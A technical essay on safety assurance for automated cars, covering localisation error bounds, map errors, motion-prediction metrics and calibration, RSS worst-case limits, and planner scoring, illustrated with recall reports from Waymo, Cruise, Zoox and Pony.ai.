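Here *δ* is the sideways position error, *l* the length of the car, *ψ* the heading error in radians and *A* the space on each side. For a car 5 m long, a heading error of 0.5° takes up 0.04 m of that space and leaves 0.71 m. If control can let the car stray up to 0.2 m from its planned line, 0.51 m remains. If the lane edge on the map can also be off by up to 0.15 m, 0.36 m remains for the position error.

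Researchers at Ford calculated limits for the largest passenger vehicle that US standards allow, 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long. In a 3.6 m freeway lane with a gentle bend, it has 0.72 m on each side. A permitted heading error of 1.5° uses up 0.15 m of that, which leaves an alert limit of 0.57 m. Tight bends on local streets reduce the space to 0.33 m and make errors along the road matter as much as errors across it. With a heading error of 0.5°, the limit there is 0.29 m in both directions. The researchers allow one failure in 100 million hours, which they got by dividing a safety target for the whole vehicle among its parts. The calculation leaves out steering error, so a real car would need tighter limits than these figures.

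The 2022 paper adds map error to the error budget. If localisation and map errors are independent, their variances add, and an equal split allows each error the total limit divided by √2. The sideways limit for staying in lane falls to 0.41 m on freeways and 0.21 m on local streets. The paper permits a higher failure rate, one per million hours, because it covers driver assistance with a human supervising. It comes from Xona Space Systems, a satellite-navigation company with a commercial interest in strict requirements, although anyone can check the geometry.

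| Operation | Alert limit | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic aircraft landing | 17 m horizontally | 10⁻⁹ per approach |
| Telling which of two parallel tracks a train is on | 2.5 m | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Automated car, US freeway (2019) | 0.57 m sideways | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Automated car, US local street (2019) | 0.29 m sideways and lengthways | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Supervised car, US freeway (2022) | 0.41 m sideways | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
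| Supervised car, US local street (2022) | 0.21 m sideways and lengthways | 10⁻⁶ per hour |

Reid, Houts and colleagues assume an aircraft's approach lasts 150 seconds, which makes its permitted failure rate about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, close to the 10⁻⁸ per hour they use for the car. But the car's position error limit on freeways, 0.57 m, is about thirty times tighter than the aircraft's.

### Do the bounds hold?

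In cities, the position error often exceeds its calculated bound, called the protection level. Maharmeh, Resende and Nashashibi tested protection levels on three recorded urban drives, with a target of at most one breach in 1,000. An existing method calculates the bound from the Kalman filter's covariance, with an allowance for unusually large errors. The sideways error exceeded that bound 34.5% of the time in a moderately built-up area, 65.9% in low-rise streets and 46.2% among tall buildings. In the low-rise streets, the bound stayed below 1 m while the true error reached 6 m.

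The replacement method raises the bound quickly when the lidar match worsens or the motion sensors disagree with the estimated movement, and lowers it slowly afterwards. On two of the drives, the error never exceeded the bound. Among the tall buildings, it exceeded the bound 1.0% of the time sideways and 1.6% lengthways, which is a large improvement but still at least ten times the target. The bounds there also reached 4 to 6 m, many times the spare width in any lane, so a car that relied on this estimate to stay in lane would have had to stop using it. A car with a good stored map should do better, since this system had only the map it built as it drove.

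The theory is least developed for the localisation methods most common in automated cars. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* calls rigorous risk calculation for lidar map matching "an unsolved and cumbersome problem" and uses individual landmarks instead. With landmarks, however, the software may match a lamp post to a neighbouring one on the map. *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (2025) offers a way to bound the risk of such mismatches.

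*Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) assumes that sensor noise stays within fixed limits and derives a region that must then contain the true position. In tests on mobile robots, the region contained it every time. This is good evidence that the method works in ordinary conditions, but very little evidence that it fails at most once in 100 million hours. To show such a rate with 95% confidence by driving alone, a developer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars running day and night 34 years. Reid and colleagues likewise conclude that vehicle tests alone cannot prove the requirement.

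### One heading error moves the whole map

If the estimated heading is wrong by 0.5°, every mapped feature 50 m ahead, including the kerb, lane lines and pedestrian crossing, appears about 0.44 m to one side of its true position. The sensors still measure other road users correctly relative to the car, but the system misplaces them all relative to the road. Everyone waiting on the pavement within 0.4 m of the kerb could appear to be standing in the road, and an error in the opposite direction could make people who have just stepped off the kerb appear to be on the pavement.

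A safety calculation that treated these five errors as independent would make the combined failure look almost impossible. The same problem arises when five missed detections share one lasting cause, except that here the shared cause, a wrong heading, affects different people at the same moment. More camera frames do not help while the heading stays wrong, but comparing the mapped lane lines with those the cameras detect might.

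Shared errors can also make the protection level too small. Suppose two position sources each have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If their errors are independent, the average of the two has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, and the protection level at 10⁻⁸ is 0.81 m. If both have the same error, averaging does not reduce it, and the correct protection level is 1.15 m. Yan and colleagues use a similar case to show that a system can have a small error at a given moment and still report an uncertainty that is systematically too low. A test of the whole vehicle at that moment would not reveal the problem, which is a fairly strong argument for examining localisation separately.

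### A correct position on a wrong map

A car's position can be known to the centimetre while the map it uses is out of date or incomplete. The 2022 budget treats map error as a small displacement of features that exist, so it does not account for a new traffic island that is missing from the map.

*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliable detection of every local change to the road as an open problem. *SceneEdited* (2025) provides city-scale maps with deliberate additions and removals, so that developers can test whether their software finds them. *RTMap* (2025) builds a map on board while it localises the car and looks for changes. Checking how well the scan fits the map covers only part of the problem, because repainted lane lines hardly alter the shapes that lidar measures. The scan would probably still fit and give the right position, even though the map's lanes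 were wrong.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) shows how an incomplete map can contribute to a crash. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. It was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 672 vehicles.

According to the filing, a collision could occur only when four conditions all held: the pole stood within the road boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; perception had given the pole a low "damage score"; the pole lay in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Nothing in the filing indicates a position error.

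Waymo changed both the software and the map. It says the map update was meant to make the map meet Waymo's own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not. Auditing the map against those specifications might therefore have prevented the crash, as might a perception test that covered damage scores. A test that only counted missed objects probably would not have, because the perception software had detected the pole but given it too low a damage score.

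### A false alarm in Fremont

False warnings about position can also cause crashes. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) describes a test drive in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021. The car was in driverless mode (NHTSA, 2022). A diagnostic check in the planning system compared position data, found a tiny rounding discrepancy, and classified it as a position mismatch, although the car's position was correct throughout. The check then shut down the whole driving system, and less than two and a half seconds later the car hit a street sign on the median. No one was injured.

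Pony.ai corrected the code that evening. The recall covered only three vehicles but was the first of an automated driving system (Hope, 2022, *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*).

A pilot who gets a warning during a partly automated approach can take over and go around, but in an empty car another part of the system has to keep driving until the car has stopped safely. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in road tunnels, defines a degraded state for when the error bound exceeds the alert limit and a separate fallback state for when the bound itself is invalid. A standard for localisation would need to specify what the car does after either kind of warning, and limit both false and missed alarms.

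### Could perception and prediction have protection levels?

Localisation already has the beginnings of a separate standard. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) notes that 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, has adopted an integrity framework for positioning by cellular signals. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) applies alert limits, protection levels and integrity risk beyond localisation, to any capability of an autonomous robot.

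In perception, error bounds work best for a pedestrian the tracker is already following. The tracker reports a covariance for her position and speed, so it could also report a bound, and an assessor could count how often her true position or speed fell outside it. But a pedestrian the detector has missed has no track, so she has no covariance or bound. Developers could try to address this by having the system treat a patch of road as clear only if the probability of an undetected person there was below a stated limit, and as occupied otherwise.

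That probability would be very hard to establish. According to Yan and colleagues, an integrity argument needs models of normal errors, how errors depend on one another, the possible faults and how often each fault occurs. Satellite engineers can list the ways a satellite's signal can go wrong and draw on decades of records, but nobody has a comparable list of the postures, carried objects and costumes that make a neural network miss a person.

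The alert limit is also harder to set for perception than for localisation, where it follows from the widths of the lane and the car, whatever planner the car uses. The limit for perception depends on distance, speed and the planner, so a regulator could not derive a single limit from the road design.

Prediction fits the model worst. A person walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 4.2 m in three seconds, in any direction. A bound wide enough to contain almost everywhere she might go would include the car's lane whenever she stood near the kerb, so the car would brake for every pedestrian on the pavement. A region that contains her later position 95% of the time is much smaller and more useful to a planner, but she will be outside it one time in twenty.

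## Prediction: forecasting what other road users will do

A pedestrian stands at the kerb, 2 m to the right of the car's path. The perception module has detected her and measured her position to within a few centimetres. Whether the car needs to brake depends on what she does over the next three seconds, which no sensor can measure. The prediction module estimates what she and every other road user nearby will do.

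### From tracks to possible futures

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) uses a common version of the task, taken from Waymo's large public dataset of recorded traffic. The predictor gets the lane map and about one second of each road user's past positions, recorded ten times a second. For each road user, it forecasts six possible paths over the next eight seconds and gives each path a probability.

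One way to produce such paths is to reason about goals. Hawasly and colleagues take possible destinations from the map, such as the exits of a junction, and work out how sensible a vehicle's recent driving would be if it were heading for each one. Suppose 30% of drivers turn left at a junction, and an approaching car has just halved its speed. If 90% of the drivers who turn left slow down like this and 10% of the others do, the probability of a left turn rises from 0.30 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. An engineer can check each step of this reasoning afterwards. The same team's software can also infer that someone is hidden from view. If a visible car's braking makes sense only when somebody is crossing behind a parked van, the software raises its estimate of the probability that somebody is there.

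Most recent predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical training method. The network predicts six possible paths for a road user, each with a probability. After each example, training moves the path nearest to the one the road user actually took closer to it and raises that path's probability. This leaves the other five free to cover other possibilities. At a fork in the road, a network trained to predict a single path would tend to produce an unrealistic one between the two branches.

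### A perfect score for the wrong forecast

To score a predictor, researchers compare its paths with what the road user went on to do in the recording. Let *y*(*t*) be the true position at time step *t*, let *ŷ*ₖ(*t*) be the position in forecast *k*, and let *T* be the last time step. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) and the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) are

minADE = minₖ (1/*T*) Σₜ |*ŷ*ₖ(*t*) − *y*(*t*)|

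minFDE = minₖ |*ŷ*ₖ(*T*) − *y*(*T*)|

Both are distances in metres, averaged over all test cases. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best forecast ends more than 2 m from the true end point. Two papers can report different values for the same forecasts because conventions differ slightly. For example, *RESET* (2023) computes minADE on the path with the nearest end point, even if another path was closer on average.

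All three scores depend only on the best forecast and not on the probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives these six paths for the pedestrian at the kerb, and she then walks straight across at 1.4 m/s.

| Forecast for the next 3 seconds | Probability | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 0.60 | 4.2 m |
| Walks along the pavement, away from the car | 0.20 | 5.9 m |
| Walks along the pavement, towards the car | 0.10 | 5.9 m |
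| Steps off the kerb and goes back | 0.05 | 4.2 m |
| Walks 1.5 m into the road and waits | 0.03 | 2.7 m |
| Walks straight across | 0.02 | 0 m |

The last forecast is exactly right, so minADE and minFDE are both zero and there is no miss. But in the most likely path she stays where she is, so a planner that acts on that path holds its speed, and the car may hit her.

The Argoverse benchmark, another collection of recorded traffic, added a score that partly accounts for this. As *Foresight in Motion* (2025) explains, brier-minFDE adds (1 − *p*)² to minFDE, where *p* is the probability of the best forecast. Here the penalty is 0.98², or 0.96, and it can never exceed 1. A rival that gave the crossing a probability of 0.90 but placed its end point 1 m too far along would score 1.01, which is worse than 0.96, even though the predictor that scored 0.96 gave the planner almost no warning.

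### What seventy per cent should mean

One pedestrian cannot show that 2% was the wrong figure, because one in fifty such people should cross. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and testing it takes many cases. Engineers sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with what happened. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) gives the usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE):

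ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |*f*ₘ − *p*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of forecasts in group *m*, *n* is the total, *p*ₘ is the average stated probability in the group, and *f*ₘ is the share that came true.

Suppose a predictor gives 100 of 1,000 pedestrians near a kerb a 70% chance of crossing and the other 900 a 2% chance. If 60 of the first group and 54 of the second (6%) cross, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.046. Despite this seemingly small error, nearly half of the people who crossed had been given only a 2% chance. Good calibration is not enough by itself either. A predictor that gave all 1,000 people the same 11.4% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the planner could not use it to identify who was more likely to cross.

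A similar problem appears in simulation results from *CoSel* (2026), which describes a driving system that can also use detections from roadside sensors. The probabilities of its forecast paths had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only about 0.01. The researchers then took 15 possible constant-speed paths for the car at each moment and compared the predicted collision risk with how often the paths touched a recorded road user. The ECE for collision risk was larger, between 0.07 and 0.08. With roadside detections, paths with a predicted risk of 0.75 touched a road user in 57% of cases, so the system was too cautious there. When the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit someone, although a planner would have no reason to slow down for such paths. Roadside sensors cut this share to 2.9%, which suggests that the car had not detected many of the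 people involved. These are not crash rates, because a real car would keep replanning.

Developers can correct part of the calibration error after training. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10% for uncorrected forecasts of whether a vehicle will change lane, and below 6% for the best model. Three standard methods of adjusting the probabilities reduced the error further. But a correction learned on one set of roads may not work on another. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in motion prediction, partly because benchmarks do not reward it.

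### Only one future gets recorded

When a predictor forecasts what a pedestrian will do, there is no correct answer yet. Three seconds later, the recording contains only one of the things she might reasonably have done. If she waited, a forecast of a 70% chance that she would cross may still have been a good one. Judging the forecast requires many similar cases, and somebody has to decide which cases count as similar.

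People also react to the car, which makes prediction harder. A pedestrian is more likely to cross if the car slows down than if it keeps its speed, so her probability of crossing depends partly on a plan the car has not made yet. Some predictors allow for this by making a separate forecast for each plan the car is considering, which is the subject of *RESET*. These predictors are difficult to test on recordings, because each recording shows only how people reacted to the plan the recording car followed.

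*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compared the usual prediction error on recorded data with how well the car then drove in simulation, and found that the two often disagreed. The difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the car accounted for 77.0% of the disagreement with one planner and 70.3% with another. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examines whether small gains in accuracy on recorded data improve driving. A standard that set a maximum minADE on recorded traffic would be easy to apply, but it would leave out most of what links a forecast to safety.

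### New cities and rare situations

Predictors also do worse in places unlike those in their training data. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained the same predictor design separately on each of 24 datasets and tested each version on the other 23. The datasets included German motorways, Chinese junctions and pedestrians in Zurich and Cyprus. The researchers trained a second network to produce a compact description of the traffic in each dataset, and used these descriptions to measure how much the datasets differed. Forecasting error tended to rise with this difference, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Differences in average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

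By this measure, Waymo's data covered most of what happens in nuScenes, a smaller dataset from Boston and Singapore, but nuScenes covered little of what happens in Waymo's data. A predictor's success in moving from one city to another is therefore weak evidence that the reverse move would work. In 20 further tests, predictors generally did worse on their old dataset after training on a new one, especially when the two datasets were very different. A company that adapts its predictor to a second city would need to test it again in the first.

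The 2026 paper on the physics-guided model reports miss rates for nine predictors in unfamiliar cities. One experiment trained them on 35,058 scenes from Pittsburgh and tested them in Boston and Singapore. Another trained them on about 49,000 scenes from six other American cities and tested them on recordings from Boston, Singapore, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. All the forecasts ran 60 time steps ahead, about six seconds. The results for six of the predictors follow.

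| Predictor | Miss rate after training in Pittsburgh | Miss rate after training in six cities |
|---|---|---|
| The new physics-guided model | 39.8% | 31.5% |
| Wayformer | 46.9% | 31.7% |
| AutoBot | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| MTR | 60.0% | 39.4% |
| SMART | 69.5% | 49.2% |
| APE | 88.9% | 76.6% |

APE did worst in both tests, although its designers built it to cope with unfamiliar places. Every predictor did better after training in six cities, but the two tests used different recordings, so variety in the training data may explain only part of the gain. The comparison also lacks results for predictors tested in the city where they trained, so nobody can say how many of the misses come from the change of city. Not every miss is dangerous. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 m in six seconds, so an error of 2.5% in its average speed is enough to count as a miss.

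Stoler and colleagues tested rare situations instead of new places. They grouped road users by their own circumstances (speed, lane, nearby signs and crossings) and by what others around them were doing, then kept some of the hardest groups out of the training data. When the road user's circumstances and the behavior of others were each familiar but their combination was new, the errors of MTR, a widely used predictor, rose by 5.0% on average. When at least one of the two was new, they rose by 14.7%, and the final error grew from 4.33 m to 5.15 m. A simple forecasting formula did about equally badly on the test cases in both experiments, so the novelty probably explains most of the difference. Two additions to the network reduced the increases to 2.8% and 11.5%.

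An average rise of 15% can hide a few very bad forecasts among many good ones. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that forecasting errors on real traffic often fall into separate clusters of low and high error, and that the pattern changes with the driving context. They used this to build a monitor that raises an alarm when a predictor's errors build up beyond what is normal for the current context. The monitor must detect some errors before it can react, so it helps more with a predictor that performs poorly in a new district than with a single bad forecast.

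### A bus, a tow truck, a driveway and a left turn

Four recalls show what bad forecasts have done on the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), for recall 23E-029, describes a crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. An articulated city bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, which at first perceived both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but Cruise's software continued to treat the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

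Remembering hidden objects is normally useful, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. In this case, the software gave more weight to the remembered front section of the bus than to the back of the bus, which the sensors detected directly as it slowed down a short distance ahead. The fault had entered the software on 12 January and affected 300 units. Cruise installed a correction two days after the crash.

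Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's movement and touched it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

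The two Waymo cars ran software with the same weakness, so their failures were not independent, just as a detector's repeated misses of one pedestrian are not independent. If two human drivers had come across the pickup, the second might well have judged it better than the first.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a calibration problem in prediction. When another vehicle crept out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stopped, a Zoox car travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the Zoox car's lane, plan its own path accordingly and then be unable to avoid a collision. This happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car, injuring nobody.

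Zoox stopped all its driverless cars. Within two days it had used simulation to show that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving in lower-speed areas. By 17 April it had updated all 270 vehicles. A higher speed leaves less room to correct a wrong forecast. With a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 36 m to stop from 40 mph and 16 m from 25 mph.

Forecasting that another vehicle will get in the way can be unsafe, as the Zoox crash and an earlier Cruise crash show. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic on 3 June 2022. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight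 on and hit the Cruise car near the back. Two people were injured, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (2022).

Cruise and the regulator, NHTSA, described the event differently. NHTSA said that the software could "incorrectly predict" the path of an oncoming vehicle. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise argued that a car in a right-turn lane could reasonably be expected to turn right, that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two risks, and that the police had found the other driver most at fault. Cruise filed the recall, which covered 80 units, after NHTSA suggested it. Both accounts can be true, because the forecast was reasonable but the car stopped where it would be hit if the forecast was wrong.

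Cruise's cars had made more than 123,560 such turns without a driver, and this was the only incident of its kind. The test set of Argoverse 2, a later version of the benchmark, has 24,984 recordings. Even if every recording showed a left turn like this, the expected number of similar incidents would be 0.2. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of another such crash from a better average score on that benchmark.

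### Bounding behaviour instead of forecasting it

An alternative to predicting what other road users will probably do is to decide the worst behaviour the car must be ready for. In April 2022, the engineers' professional association IEEE published a standard for this approach, IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022). It lists common driving situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and specifies which movements of other road users a developer must assume a limit for in each. When the car is following another vehicle, the limit is on how hard that vehicle might brake. When someone is crossing the road, the limits include how fast that person might move.

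The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. An IEEE overview of the standard (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard does not set the numbers, but a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing them. A few limits already existed in law. German rules, for example, let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

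The standard covers assumptions and does not test predictors. IEEE's working group states that prediction and perception errors are outside the standard's scope, and that compliance does not guarantee a safe system. A company could therefore comply and still have a predictor as overconfident as the one in Las Vegas.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such limits into driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They formalised five rules of common sense: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. The rule about following gives a minimum distance

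*d* = *vt* + ½*ct*² + (*v* + *ct*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *t* is the response time of the car behind. During that time the car behind may accelerate at up to *c*, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

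Suppose one car follows another, both at 50 km/h. The car behind has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at a guaranteed rate of at least 6 m/s². The car in front brakes at up to 10 m/s², the German limit. The car behind needs up to 6.9 + 0.3 + 18.5 = 25.7 m to stop, and the car in front needs at least 9.6 m, so the minimum gap is about 16 m.

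The proof that this prevents collisions is short. As long as the gap exceeds the minimum, the cars cannot be touching. When the gap falls to the minimum, the car behind has to respond as the formula assumes. The formula ensures that it then stops in time or gets back to a safe gap, after which the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof for movement along the lane. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS breaks safety down into checkable conditions rather than prescribing how to drive. A developer can apply these conditions to any planner, including one that uses a neural network.

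### Too wide or too narrow

The proof holds only while other road users stay within the assumed limits. Suppose the developer had assumed that the car in front would brake at no more than 8 m/s², which allows a gap of 13.6 m. If that car then brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind can hit it at about 19 km/h. No ordinary braking limit covers a car that runs into a wall, because it stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

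Wider limits quickly become impractical. To be ready for a car in front that stops instantly, the car behind needs a gap of 26 m at 50 km/h and 115 m at 120 km/h, instead of 16 m and 60 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such an assumption "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". Pedestrians are a harder case. Measurements published in IEEE's overview include average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at junctions, 4.6 m/s for a fast jaywalker and 12.4 m/s for the fastest runner. The car in the example needs 2.8 s to stop, so a limit of 1.9 m/s would make it allow for anyone within about 5 m of its path. Raising the limit to 12.4 m/s would extend that distance to 35 m, which in a city includes everyone on both pavements.

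Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the limits, because a limit amounts to a public decision about what drivers may expect of one another. The limits could differ for wet or icy roads. They also argue that no car can avoid every crash, so the aim should be a car that never causes one. This addresses blame better than it addresses safety, since a pedestrian who runs faster than the limit can still be hit.

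Another reply is to measure how people behave. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied IEEE's method to driving data to derive numerical limits. A limit is also easier to test than a forecast. To check the 8 m/s² limit, a developer can count how often drivers brake harder than that and put the rate into the safety case, without deciding what each driver was likely to do. The limits would still need checking in each new place, for the same reason that forecasts do.

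Developers can also combine prediction with worst-case checks. The predictor anticipates ordinary behaviour so that the car can drive smoothly, while a separate check rejects any plan that would be unsafe in the worst case it considers. IEEE's overview gives an example in which one component plans the path and another monitors it. Hawasly and colleagues see RSS as compatible with their own approach but consider its requirements weak, and want rules that cover more of what good driving involves.

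A check of this kind would probably have prevented the crash with the bus. The back of the bus was in view, so a car that kept the RSS distance from it would not have needed to know how the front was moving, provided that its tracker measured the rear section's speed correctly. It is less clear that the check would have helped with the left turn. A developer who assumed that oncoming traffic keeps to the 25 mph limit would have underestimated the oncoming car's speed by 15 mph, but allowing for 40 mph at every junction would make the automated car wait a long time to turn left.

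## Planning and control: a wrong action from correct inputs

A planner can choose a bad path even with an accurate object list and good forecasts, and a controller can fail to follow a good path.

### Choosing a path

Many planners propose several paths, score each one and pick the best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example called PDM-Closed. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route and assumes every other road user will keep the same speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (on the centre line, 1 m to its left and 1 m to its right).

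An older formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets the acceleration along each candidate:

d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *a* the acceleration limit, *s* the distance to the vehicle in front and *s*\* the distance the car tries to keep. Developers can change the exponent, but 4 is a common choice. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 13.9 m/s, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a desired distance of 20 m. If the vehicle in front is 40 m away, the car accelerates at 0.48 m/s². If it is 20 m away, the car slows at 0.27 m/s².

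PDM-Closed simulates four seconds of driving along each candidate trajectory and picks the one with the highest score. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner triggers an emergency stop.

The scoring closely follows that of nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*. Four of its measures are multipliers, so failing one can reduce the whole score to zero: causing no collision, staying on the drivable surface, driving in the right direction and making some progress. The other four form a weighted average. With *T* for keeping enough time to a possible collision, *P* for progress along the route, *S* for obeying the speed limit and *C* for comfort, each between 0 and 1, the score is

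score = (product of the multipliers) × (5*T* + 5*P* + 4*S* + 2*C*) / 16

Suppose a planner has three candidates when the pedestrian steps out 23 m ahead. The values in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Multipliers | *T* | *P* | *S* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 50 km/h | 0 (hits the pedestrian) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.5 (wrong side of the road) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
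| Brake hard in lane | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |

The planner chooses to brake. If the developers had left out the rule about the wrong side of the road, the swerve would have scored 0.88 and the planner would have chosen it, although every input was correct.

### Following the path

The controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking. In nuPlan, a linear quadratic regulator does this by choosing the commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the path and squared control effort. A "bicycle model", which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, then calculates where the simulated car goes.

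The same model shows how much a steering fault matters. A car with wheelbase *L* and its front wheels at angle *δ* follows a circle of radius *L*/tan *δ*. With a 2.8 m wheelbase and the wheels 1° off, the radius is 160 m, and after one second at 50 km/h the car is 0.6 m off its path, most of the 0.75 m it has to spare in a 3.5 m lane. Normally the controller would measure this deviation, called the tracking error, and correct it much sooner. But if the steering responds late, each correction is based on an error that has since changed, and the car can overshoot and start to weave.

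Actuators, the parts that move the steering and apply the brakes, can also fail. If worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h instead of stopping just short of her.

Control is nevertheless the easiest module to assure. Its inputs are a planned path and a few measurements of the car's motion, and the physics is well understood. Engineers can often prove a bound on the error. Suppose the controller reduces a sideways error *e* at a rate *ke*, while wind, road slope and imperfect steering push the car sideways at no more than *D*. Then

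d*e*/d*t* ≤ *D* − *ke*

When *e* reaches *D*/*k*, the right-hand side is zero, so an error that starts below *D*/*k* can never exceed it. With *D* = 0.1 m/s and *k* = 0.5 per second, the bound is 0.2 m. Engineers can measure *D* and *k* on a test track. The measured values hold only while the tyres grip, so an icy road needs different values.

The car can also check its own control while driving. If the controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the motion sensors measure only 4 m/s², the software can detect the weak brakes within a fraction of a second. This check can't detect a missed pedestrian, because the miss creates no difference between the commanded and measured motion.

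Engineers handle the remaining faults with methods that predate automated driving and that ISO 26262 builds on. They list the ways each part can fail, such as a stuck valve or a lost signal, then trace the effect on the car and add a backup where the effect is dangerous. Nobody can write a similar list for planning, because a planner can work exactly as built and still have the wrong priorities.

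### Moving off too soon

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. If the software calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, it could override the rule to stay stopped and decide to move off.

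The courtesy feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new forecasts, the software treated the car as being in the way during stops for school buses. Waymo does not say whether the new forecasts were less accurate than the old ones. Even more accurate forecasts could have triggered a badly ranked rule, so a better score for the prediction module would not have ruled out this failure.

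Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem but no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way.

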